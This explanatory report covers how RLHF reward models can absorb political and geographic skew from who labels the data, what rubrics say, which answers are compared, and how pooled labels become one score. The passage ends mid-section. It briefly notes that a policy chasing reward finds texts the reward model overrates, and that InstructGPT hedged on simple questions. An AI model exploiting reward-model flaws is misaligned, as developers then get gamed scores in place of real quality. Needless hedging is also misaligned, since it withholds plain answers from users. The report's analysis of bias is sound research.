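# How RLHF reward models can inherit political and geographic skew from their training data

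## What a reward model is and what skew in it means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers in pairs, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which is higher for answers it predicts people are more likely to choose. These numbers then guide the language model's training.

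A reward model learns the preferences of particular people. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that OpenAI's procedure for training InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly OpenAI's contractors and researchers. If such a group leans to one side of politics, or knows one part of the world much better than the rest, the reward model's scores may lean the same way, and so may the chat model trained on them. For years hardly anyone could check whether this was happening. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) pointed out in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that finished chat models received heavy scrutiny, while developers seldom released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously, even though values enter the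 system at the reward-modelling stage.

### From a base model to a chat model

Training begins with a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict the next piece of text, mostly from web pages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a base model and a chatbot continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answers George W. Bush, then continues with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia in text that resembles a badly copied web page. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, gives the name and the dates in office and stops. This further training is called post-training, and its classic form has four steps.

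The developers first fine-tune the base model on text that consists only of prompts followed by good answers. The task is still to predict the next word, but the model learns from these examples to answer prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this.

Next they collect preference pairs. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to one prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. Ouyang and colleagues instead had annotators rank four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, because a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs and takes much less work than 36 separate comparisons.

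The third step is to fit the reward model. In practice, the developers take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and replace the layer that outputs word probabilities with a small layer that outputs a single number. They then train this network on the preference pairs. The reward model therefore starts with whatever the base model absorbed from its training text, and the pairs adjust it from there.

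In the last step, the language model trains against the reward model and is now called the "policy", the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. No one labels answers in this step, and Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts for which they had collected no human judgments.

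Training recipes in 2026 have more stages than this, and many repeat them in rounds. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of post-training, alongside a newer method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether code runs or a sum is correct. The last training stage of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 combined both methods. No program can check an answer on immigration or the merits of a foreign government this way, so on such topics training presumably still relies mostly on learned preferences.

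### How comparisons become scores

To get from "this answer is better" to a number, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If a reward model scores two answers to the prompt "Should my city charge drivers to enter the centre?", giving answer A 1.8 and answer B 0.8, the reward gap (the difference between the scores) is 1.0. The formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators would choose A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. With a gap of zero, it predicts 50 of 100.

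Fitting means choosing the network's parameters so that these predictions agree with the labels. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

If the annotator chose A, the loss in the example is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together. If annotators make the same choice in enough similar pairs, B's score ends up above A's. The loss doesn't depend on why an annotator chose a response, so choosing it for its clearer explanation has the same effect as choosing it for its more congenial opinion.

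The formula contains only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 11.8 and 10.8 would give the same probability and the same loss as 1.8 and 0.8. The zero point is a convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written example answers averaged zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states more generally that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt, even a different constant for each prompt, changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

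This has an awkward consequence for anyone looking for skew. That an answer in favour of tax cuts scores 1.2 means nothing until one knows what a comparable answer against tax cuts scores on the same prompt. Nor does it help much to find that answers about Ghana score lower on average than answers about France, if the answers belong to different prompts, because the loss never ties the two levels together. (There is an exception. In rejection sampling, a simpler way of using a reward model, developers fine-tune on the best-scoring answers only. Lambert describes a variant that takes the top answers across all prompts at once, and there a low level for prompts about Ghana would push Ghana out of the training data.)

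### The training objective

If the policy simply chased the highest score, it would soon find odd texts that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore have it maximise reward minus a penalty:

expected reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The first term is the average score of the answers that the policy writes. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. It is the average, over the answers that the policy now writes, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. An answer that is twice as probable as before contributes 0.69, and the divergence is zero when nothing has changed. The number β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point to gain reward. Rafailov and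 colleagues write that the penalty is there to keep the policy among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

The size of the gap between two answers' scores matters as well as its direction. Yang (2025) says in *Reward Model Perspectives* that any two reward models with the same preference rankings will produce the same trained model. That is a little too strong, because a gap of 2 justifies a much larger departure from the starting model than a gap of 0.2, even though both put the same answer first. The section on the finished chat model gives the exact solution of the objective, which shows how much larger.

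Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Because the pairs and the objective are the same, skew in the pairs can still reach the policy.

### Four things that "bias" can mean

Skew here means a systematic gap in reward between matched answers, which respond to the same prompt and are as alike as possible except in the one respect under study. The term is neutral, since a developer might want some of these gaps and defend them.

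Four different findings tend to travel under the name of bias, and they need different tests. (The scores in the examples below are invented.)

Political skew is a gap in the scores a reward model gives to answers that differ in political position but match in accuracy, style and length. For example, a reward model might give 1.4 to an answer in favor of raising the minimum wage and 0.9 to an answer against it, though both are 80 words long and free of false statements. If the same side scores higher across many such pairs, the reward model has a political skew. To measure it, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, each pair on one topic and as similar in style and length as the model could make them. They divided the difference between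 the two sides' average scores by the spread of the scores, so that reward models with wider or narrower score ranges could be compared. The matching matters because some reward models score longer answers higher whatever they contain, so a difference in length could be mistaken for political skew.

A reward model can also favour a country's opinions when the text mentions no country. In a hypothetical example, 80 percent of people in one country and 40 percent in another say yes when asked whether grown children have a duty to support their parents. The reward model gives "yes" a score of 0.5 and "no" a score of 0.7. The same exponential formula converts these scores into shares, with 45 percent for "yes", which is far closer to the second country. Yang uses this conversion to compare reward models with groups of survey respondents, and expresses the match as a number between 0 and 1. The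 same method could also compare reward models with countries.

A reward model can also favour a country itself, which is different from matching the opinions of its people. Suppose someone asks for a good place to spend a semester abroad, and two answers are identical except that one recommends Germany and the other Brazil. The Germany answer could score 0.6 higher even if the reward model closely tracks Brazilian survey answers. The same favouritism can show up across prompts as a difference between score gaps. A warm answer to "Would I enjoy a holiday in Portugal?" might score 1.0 higher than a cool one, while the gap for the same question about Ghana is only 0.2. These gaps can be compared, although the raw scores cannot, because each gap is between answers to the same prompt.

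In this report, geographic skew means a systematic reward gap that depends on either which country an answer is about or which country's opinions it matches. Where the difference matters, later sections identify which kind a study measured.

Factual errors do not count as skew in the sense above, which requires the answers to be matched in accuracy. Suppose a reward model scores "Lagos" above "Abuja" when asked for the capital of Nigeria. This is a mistake, since Abuja replaced Lagos as the capital in 1991, and such mistakes may well be more common for some countries than for others, which would be worth knowing. But the gap in scores is not skew, because only one of the answers is correct. For the same reason, a gap in favour of "Abuja" is correct scoring rather than skew.

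The distinction between political skew and factual error is the hardest to maintain in practice. Fulay and colleagues matched their statements on topic, style and length, but did not require the two sides to be equally accurate. On a subject such as climate change, part of a gap in scores could come from one statement being closer to the evidence. They note that a factual question can become political over time, and that their idea of what counts as political is Western and centred on the United States. A pair of statements that Americans would readily sort into left and right may not divide opinion that way in Indonesia, so a single measure of political skew for the whole world is probably not meaningful.

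### Why a skewed score can matter more than a skewed label

If an annotator with strong views on rent control labels one pair by those views and ignores the quality of the answers, the damage is small. In 2022, OpenAI had annotators rank at least four answers for each of 33,000 prompts, which makes at least about 200,000 pairs, and another annotator may err the other way on the next pair.

Once many labels lean in one direction, though, the fitted score does too, and training applies that score to every answer the policy samples. This includes answers on subjects no annotator saw, because the network extends whatever pattern it found in the pairs. A score gap of 0.2 would be hard to notice in a single comparison, where it moves the predicted choice from 50 to 55 percent. In policy training, however, it pushes the policy in the same direction each time the subject comes up, and no person reviews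 the score before the update. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) warns that models can amplify the implicit biases of the people who evaluate answers. It also notes that earlier work had found ChatGPT models more politically biased after RLHF, but that the exact reason remained unclear.

Skew is easier to look for in a reward model's score than when it is spread across 200,000 labels. Chat models often refuse political questions or change their answer with the wording of the prompt. Yang points out that a reward model avoids refusals and unusable replies, since it returns a number for any text. A researcher can give it thousands of matched answers and compare their scores.

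## Who compares the answers and what instructions they follow

Four factors affect preference labels before the reward model is trained: where the annotators live, how the developer selects them, what they are told to reward, and which prompts and answers they see. Where annotators live is the easiest factor to describe, but the evidence so far doesn't clearly show that it is the most important.

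### Where the annotators come from

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Nineteen of them answered a survey from Ouyang and colleagues. By nationality, 22 percent (four people) were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American, and seven other countries had 5 percent each. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree. OpenAI's annotators for an earlier project on summarizing text were more likely to be White and American, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020).

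Anthropic's early preference data, the helpful-harmless dataset, came from US-based crowdworkers writing in English, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). OpenAssistant, a 2023 collection of chat conversations that people wrote and rated, included more languages but was mostly in English and Spanish.

Two later datasets tried to include a wider range of raters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, who talked with 21 language models and rated the answers from "terrible" to "perfect". The sample included groups of about 300 from Britain and the United States, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample still skews White, Western and educated. *PRISM-X* (2026) nevertheless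 reused the dataset for experiments on personalised models because few others have the necessary features.

The largest dataset is Community Alignment, which Meta collected in 2025. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents it and gives the comparison figures for the two older datasets in the table.

| Dataset | Annotators | Where they come from | Non-English share | What they judge by |
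|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 | Mostly the US and Southeast Asia | 4% at most | OpenAI's written guidelines |
| Helpful-harmless | 115, of whom 28 gave most of the labels | United States | 0% | Which answer is more helpful or harmless |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | 1% | Their own view, without guidelines |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | India 1,192, Brazil 703, US 672, Italy 531, France 505 | 66% | "Personal Opinion Only" |

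The published surveys for InstructGPT and PRISM have no question on political views. Community Alignment's does, and the answers lean left in four of its five countries. (The figures below combine "somewhat" and "very"; the remaining annotators gave no position or said they did not think of themselves in this way.)

| Country | Left | Centre | Right | Finished post-secondary education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
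| Brazil | 36% | 16% | 20% | 74% |
| France | 26% | 16% | 16% | 77% |
| India | 18% | 27% | 18% | 82% |
| Italy | 27% | 15% | 9% | 75% |
| United States | 33% | 25% | 17% | 77% |

Zhang and colleagues also built smaller subsets with a more balanced mix of ages, genders and ethnicities. They did not balance these subsets by politics, and the American one leans left slightly more than the full sample does. It would take a national poll with the same wording to tell whether these annotators are further left than the rest of their country.

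None of this describes the people who label data for commercial models in 2026. The accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2020 to 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) bases its description on the InstructGPT paper and notes that OpenAI discloses few details. It adds that users in 193 countries could give feedback by January 2024, which would widen the pool of raters considerably if their ratings reach a reward model. Outsiders can seldom check this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) notes that the datasets open to study do not reliably identify which annotator gave which label.

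### How well the word "Western" fits

"Western" describes the helpful-harmless annotators well enough but fits InstructGPT's badly, since Filipinos and Bangladeshis together outnumbered Americans in the survey by more than two to one. Nearly everything else in the InstructGPT project was American. OpenAI wrote the guidelines, its customers supplied most of the prompts, and the waiting list for becoming a customer had started with OpenAI's own employees. An annotator in Manila who ranks answers to an English prompt by a rubric from California is applying someone else's standard, so the label may be weak evidence of opinion in the Philippines.

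In Community Alignment, more than half of the annotators live in India or Brazil. But the labelling company screened everyone for some English proficiency, because the task instructions were in English even for people who rated answers in Hindi. Zhang and colleagues warn that the data may not represent people who speak no English. They also found education the hardest trait to balance. Across these datasets, annotators are more alike in speaking English and having a university education than in where they live.

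### How much an annotator's background changes the labels

Raters' location matters only to the extent that people in different places would label the same answers differently. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 records for safety datasets that reported both the demographics and the geography of their raters, and found eight. The raters had judged how offensive or unsafe texts, images and chatbot answers were.

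They compared cultures using the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries on two axes drawn from the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. They modeled each rating as a function of the item, the individual rater, and the rater's age, gender and (where known) ethnicity. They then added the rater's cultural zone on the map to the model and checked whether the unexplained differences between raters shrank.

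Adding the zone improved the predictions significantly in six of the eight datasets, but the effect was modest. The unexplained variance between raters fell by 4.6 percent on average, and CulturalFrames accounts for much of that drop. In that dataset, where people rated stereotypes in generated images, the variance fell by 18.5 percent, compared with an average of about 2.7 percent in the other seven. CulturalFrames also gave each culture its own set of images, so it is hard to separate the effect of the raters' culture from the effect of the images. In PRISM, the variance fell by 1.1 percent.

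On some items, though, raters disagree sharply. All five raters from countries with traditional and self-expression values marked a comment disparaging the Roman Catholic Church as offensive, while none of the eight from countries with secular and self-expression values did. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that in most of the datasets, about a tenth of the items would probably seem unsafe to raters from one quadrant of the map and safe to raters from the other three. With a stricter threshold, the share drops to about 3 percent.

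Those are safety ratings, and the results might differ for preference pairs. PRISM's data is closer to preference pairs. Kirk and colleagues ranked its 21 models by participants' choices, then repeated the ranking by region. One model rose seven places among participants in Africa, and another fell seven places among those in Asia. Some of that could be chance, since the order of the leading models also changed across random groups of 100 participants.

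Annotators' answers also vary with their education and politics. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 crowdworkers pairs of similar comments about different social groups and asked whether a moderator should treat the two comments alike. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.79 times as high for crowdworkers whose education ended with high school as for those with a bachelor's degree. If 30 percent of the graduates accepted it, for example, about 25 percent of the high school group would. Political independents had 0.81 times the odds of Democrats, and Republicans had 1.10 times the odds of Democrats, though the difference between Republicans and Democrats was not statistically significant.

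Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries as Community Alignment. On the two Inglehart-Welzel axes, people differed widely within each country, and country explained little of the variation. Replacing American annotators with Indian ones may therefore change the labels less than changing which Americans or which Indians a developer hires.

### Selecting annotators who agree with the researchers

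OpenAI screened contractors on four criteria. Ouyang and colleagues labelled a set of prompts and answers, marking anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including political content, and measured how often each candidate marked the same items. They also compared each candidate's rankings of several answers to the same prompts with their own. Both tests had a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement. The other two criteria were a writing test on delicate prompts and the candidate's own account of which cultural groups' sensitivities they could recognise.

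A pool chosen this way can span ten countries and still be narrow in its judgments. The tests did not require political agreement with the researchers, since a candidate could flag a remark about immigration as sensitive regardless of their own views on immigration. But such agreement could have mattered more in the ranking test, where a candidate who consistently preferred answers the researchers disliked would have scored badly, whatever the reason.

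Some evidence suggests that the screening made little difference. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without a screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT's answers over those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, about as often as the screened group did. Its members also agreed with one another slightly more often, 77 percent of the time compared with 73 percent for the screened group. But only about 8 percent of the prompts in the reward model's training set asked for opinionated content, and about 1 percent asked for a moral judgment. Similar judgments of summaries and short stories are weak evidence of how the two groups would have compared answers about abortion or a border dispute.

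Other developers used different criteria to select annotators. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Anthropic chose people who wrote well, expecting them to be better judges of answers. For Community Alignment, auditors graded the annotators' written explanations, which had to be in English, and Meta removed more than 350 people who failed repeated quality checks.

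Selection also continues after hiring, because some people do far more of the work than others. In a related Anthropic project, 324 Americans tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, and about 50 of them made some 80 percent of the attempts, according to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). In the helpful-harmless data, 28 people gave most of the labels. A demographic table that counts each annotator once can therefore differ substantially from one weighted by how many of the reward model's training labels each person gave.

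### A rubric or a personal opinion

OpenAI told annotators to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and to put helpfulness first during training. Its guidelines for final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness first instead. They also warned against American assumptions, such as taking "football" to mean American football or "the president" to mean the US president. The same document explained truthfulness with two examples about whether Hillary Clinton had gone to prison. Rewarding the correct answer in such cases doesn't skew the model, but an annotator in Dhaka has to know some American politics to recognize it. When a case was unclear, annotators asked the researchers in a shared chat room.

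Instructions like these can affect the finished model. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with fairly clear answers, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows. If so, the reward model learned the habit from the labels, and a single line in a rubric changed InstructGPT's behaviour on questions that the rubric's writers had not had in mind, so a line about balance or contested topics could do the same.

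Community Alignment gave its annotators nearly the opposite instruction, which was to rely on their own preferences and ignore what "the company or others might value". PRISM gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good. When annotators use their own judgment, their backgrounds can directly affect the labels, so it matters more if the pool is left-leaning or highly educated. A fixed rubric makes the annotators' backgrounds matter less and the views of whoever wrote the rubric matter more.

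None of these projects had the same annotators compare the same answers under both kinds of instruction, so the size of the difference is unknown. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how instructions affect the labels.

### What the annotators get to choose from

The prompts are the first limit on which subjects the comparisons cover. For part of Community Alignment, Meta had Llama 3.3 70B draft prompts on everyday subjects and told it to avoid politics, misinformation and human rights. Annotators could still bring up politics in their own prompts. PRISM instead asked participants to raise something controversial in their community or country, which produced many conversations about abortion and the Israel-Palestine conflict. The choice of subject still depended on where participants came from, with Americans asking about abortion more often than participants from any other region.

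The answers being compared also limit which preferences the labels can record. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss". One person would like an answer that draws on their faith, and another would like secular advice. If the model produces two secular answers, the label cannot record the first person's preference, however carefully the developer chose the annotators.

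To find out how often this happens, they compared the answers preferred by 15,000 survey participants with those written by 21 language models. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and, for each, chose among four answers: two leaning towards opposite ends of a value axis, one balanced, and one that Llama gave by default. The models wrote their own answers to the same prompts, and GPT-4o placed these on the same axes.

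People's preferences spread out in all directions around the balanced middle. In English, the models' answers fell almost entirely in the secular and self-expression corner, and only 41 percent of people had preferences within the models' range. These people scored at least as secular and as self-expressive as the lowest scores of any model. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

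Drawing more samples does not help much, because the answers tend to resemble each other. Of the sets of four answers sampled in the usual way, only 15 percent contained an answer that leaned traditional, and 30 percent contained one that leaned towards survival values. When Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write all four answers at once and make them "represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60 and 53 percent.

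They also tested whether strongly one-sided labels could make up for similar answers. GPT-4o chose the more traditional answer to every PRISM prompt, as a committed traditionalist might, and they trained Llama 3.1 8B on these labels with direct preference optimization. If training had no effect, the trained model's answer would be more traditional than the original model's in half of all comparisons.

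| Answers in the training pairs | New model more traditional |
|---|---|
| Sampled from one model in the usual way | 49% |
| PRISM's original answers, from 21 models | 56% |
| Written together to represent diverse values | 81% |

With ordinary answers, labels that always favoured tradition barely changed the model. This complicates the idea that Western annotators pass on Western preferences. When all the answers lean the same way, choosing between them can convey little of the annotators' own preferences, so the model's leanings presumably stay close to those it already had from the base model and earlier training.

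Community Alignment widens the range of answers by prompting Llama for diverse values. In the first round of each conversation, three of the four answers come from that prompt and the fourth is Llama's default. In later rounds, all four come from the prompt. Because Llama generates every answer, annotators in Brazil or India still choose among the values that one American company's model can express.

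### When a model does the labelling

UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, takes its labels from GPT-4, which judged answers written by several language models. GPT-4 also ranked the answers in Nectar, the training data for a reward model called Starling. The annotator's location doesn't apply here, but the other filters remain. People chose GPT-4 as the judge and wrote its instructions on what to reward, and language models wrote the answers.

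When GPT-4 labels a preference dataset, its judgments reflect its own training text, the people who labelled OpenAI's preference data, OpenAI's guidelines, and the instructions of whoever built the new dataset. Nobody outside OpenAI can describe those labellers in any detail. A single AI annotator may also be more uniform than a human pool, because GPT-4 brings much the same leaning to every pair of answers, while some of the leanings of 115 people will differ.

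Developers can narrow the AI annotator's discretion with a constitution, a written set of principles for comparing answers. Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022. It gives the drafters' values more influence, though outsiders can read the principles if the developer publishes them. But the principles that most people accept may not settle contested cases. Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM's participants to rate the importance of various traits in an AI. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little disagreement. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with ratings spread across the scale. A constitution built only from widely accepted principles would leave an AI annotator to rely on its defaults when two accurate, fluent answers disagree about immigration.

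AI annotators follow a criterion fairly well when it is clearly defined. Given a detailed definition of traditional and secular values or of survival and self-expression values, GPT-4o matched the hand labels on Zhang and colleagues' survey answers in 80 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the language and the pair of values.

Using a model in place of people from a particular culture is harder. Saakyan and colleagues had four models predict whether raters from each quarter of the Inglehart-Welzel map would call an item unsafe. On the one dataset with ratings from all four quarters, none of the models consistently did better than labeling every item unsafe. All four were small, and stronger models might do better. Fine-tuned models were more useful for identifying items on which cultures were likely to disagree, which a developer could then send to human annotators in several countries.

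## How an uneven sample of judgments becomes one score

Developers normally pool all annotators' choices before fitting a reward model, so the model has no information about who gave each label. Where groups of annotators disagree, the model still produces a single score, which depends on how many people from each group took part.

### A worked example

Suppose two answers to a prompt are equally good, but one leans towards the views of group A and the other towards those of group B. Members of group A choose the A-leaning answer 70 percent of the time. Members of group B choose it 20 percent of the time. If 80 percent of the labels come from group A, the A-leaning answer wins this share of the comparisons:

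0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals this share. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the reward gap gives ln(0.60 / 0.40), or +0.41. If the two groups supply equal numbers of labels, the share is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45, and the gap is ln(0.45 / 0.55), or −0.20. The answers and each group's preferences are unchanged, but the reward model now scores the B-leaning answer higher.

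| Group A's share of the labels | A-leaning answer wins | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | +0.41 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | −0.85 |

Collecting more labels from the same 80/20 sample makes the developer more confident in +0.41 but brings the estimate no closer to −0.20. The fitted gap will usually fall within about 0.4 of +0.41 with 100 independent labels, and within 0.04 with 10,000.

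The two groups in the example are far apart, differing by 50 points. Moving group A's share from 50 to 80 percent changes the pooled rate by 0.3 times that difference, or 15 points. The education groups in the crowdworker survey by Lerner and colleagues differed by only about five points, so the same change in the sample would move the pooled rate by about 1.5 points and the reward gap by about 0.07.

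There is some direct evidence that the sample matters. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compares models fine-tuned on ratings from liberals with models fine-tuned on ratings from conservatives. Those trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness, consistently across seven model architectures, but did not differ in toxicity. The effect is narrow, and the ratings were not about political opinions.

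Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice, which widens the gap. If three annotators drawn at random from the 80/20 sample vote on each pair, the A-leaning answer wins the majority vote on 65 percent of pairs, and the gap rises from 0.41 to 0.61. With five annotators it rises to 0.77. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent projects take majority votes and discard the minority's labels as noise.

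### Why the fitted score behaves like a Borda count

With two answers, the one that wins more comparisons gets the higher score. With three or more, the result can be less obvious. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard fitting ranks answers by their Borda count.

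The Borda count is a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. For preference pairs, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another answer to the same prompt. The count ranges from 0 for an answer that always loses to 1 for one that always wins.

If the model's average predicted win rate for an answer were below the actual rate, raising that answer's score would lower the loss. If it were above, lowering the score would do the same. At the lowest loss, the two rates must therefore be equal for every answer. Since the predicted rate rises with the score, a higher actual win rate means a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons. It also assumes that each answer's score can change without affecting the others, which a real network doesn't allow.

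In a hypothetical example, annotators rank three answers to one prompt: A-leaning, balanced and B-leaning. Sixty percent rank them in that order. The other 40 percent rank the balanced answer first, the B-leaning answer second and the A-leaning answer last.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 40% against A-leaning, 100% against B-leaning | 0.70 | 1.55 |
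| A-leaning | 60% against each | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| B-leaning | 40% against A-leaning, 0% against balanced | 0.20 | 0 |

The balanced answer gets the highest score, although 60 percent of annotators prefer the A-leaning one to it. Its score is 0.31 higher than the A-leaning answer's, so the reward model predicts that about 58 percent of annotators would choose it over that answer, but only 40 percent do.

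A Borda count could limit political skew because it favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues mention the usual criticism that it also favours bland answers.

The result also depends on which answers the annotators saw. Without the B-leaning answer, which nobody ranked first, the A-leaning answer beats the balanced one by 60 to 40 and gets the higher score. Adding near-copies of an answer can also change the scores, and model-written answers tend to resemble each other. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, though the developer must first decide what counts as similar.

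Annotators can also manipulate a Borda count. If the 60 percent pretended to like the balanced answer least, its count would drop from 0.70 to 0.40 and their favourite would win.

### Strength of preference

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises high-school students on university applications. Eighty percent of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Most of the feedback therefore favors answers that don't mention the grant, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

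As an invented example, suppose that mentioning the grant takes 1 unit of benefit from each high-income student and gives each low-income student 20. The average benefit is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so mentioning it does more good than harm. If everyone votes in their own interest, the answer that mentions the grant still loses 80 percent of comparisons, and the fitted gap is −1.39. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. They don't conclude that developers should simply give more weight to strong feelings, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

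Their own method, distributional preference learning, tries to detect the disagreement. The reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version the range is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the predicted probability is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide range is a sign that something outside the text affects how people judge the answer.

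They tested the method on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. Annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the reward model's training data didn't indicate which. The text explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpful half and 77 percent for the harmless half, but only 53 percent for the two together, so the method had detected the conflict between the two criteria without labels. Another version ranked answers by the low end of their estimated score ranges. It ranked the harmful answer higher on 13 percent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, compared with 25 percent for a standard reward model, but was two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness.

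In this case the hidden difference was in the instructions, and political disagreement might be harder for the method to detect. The method also measures disagreement only within the sample. With an 80/20 sample, group B supplies a fifth of the judgments used to estimate each range, and a group from which nobody was hired supplies none.

Recording which labels came from the same person would help. If each annotator gives only one label, a 50 percent win rate could mean that nobody cares or that two camps have strong, opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to tell these cases apart.

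### Shared bias and individual bias

An annotator may also favour some feature that has nothing to do with quality. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give annotator k a bias θ_k towards answers with a given attribute, and split it into two parts:

θ_k = θ̄ + ε_k

Here θ̄ is the average bias of all the annotators, and ε_k is annotator k's deviation from that average. Three annotators with biases of 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6 have an average bias of 1.0 and deviations of +0.4, 0 and −0.4.

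A reward model can absorb the shared part by scoring every answer with the attribute 1.0 higher, because the attribute is visible in the text. It can't absorb the deviations, because they depend on who is judging, which the text doesn't reveal. It's also impossible to tell from the labels whether the 1.0 is a bias. If the attribute really made answers better by 1.0 and the annotators' biases were only +0.4, 0 and −0.4, the annotators would make the same choices.

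A "shared" bias is the average across the people sampled, so some of them may not have it. In the first worked example, the two groups lean in opposite directions, with gaps of +0.85 and −1.39 when fitted separately. The average across an 80/20 sample is still +0.40, and the reward model treats it like any other sign of quality.

Ferrara and colleagues tested the idea by adding a signature to each answer in UltraFeedback, using first names associated with women or men and with Black or White Americans. They simulated 60 annotators who on average favoured women's names and Black names by about 1.0 each. Models trained on these preferences with direct preference optimization learned both biases almost completely, putting the favoured names in 96 to 99 percent of signatures, up from about half.

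Disagreement weakened the signal somewhat. One class of 20 annotators leaned against the Black names. In pairs that differed only in the name, the Black names won by a reward gap of 0.70, which was smaller than the average bias of 1.13. Individual deviations can therefore reduce the fitted gap, even though the reward model can't represent them.

### From a few political examples to every political answer

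Few prompts in InstructGPT's reward data asked for opinions, so its reward model had to score most political answers by features that labelers had preferred in other comparisons. The simplest kind of reward model scores a text by a weighted sum of its features, and training gives each feature a single weight that applies to every subject.

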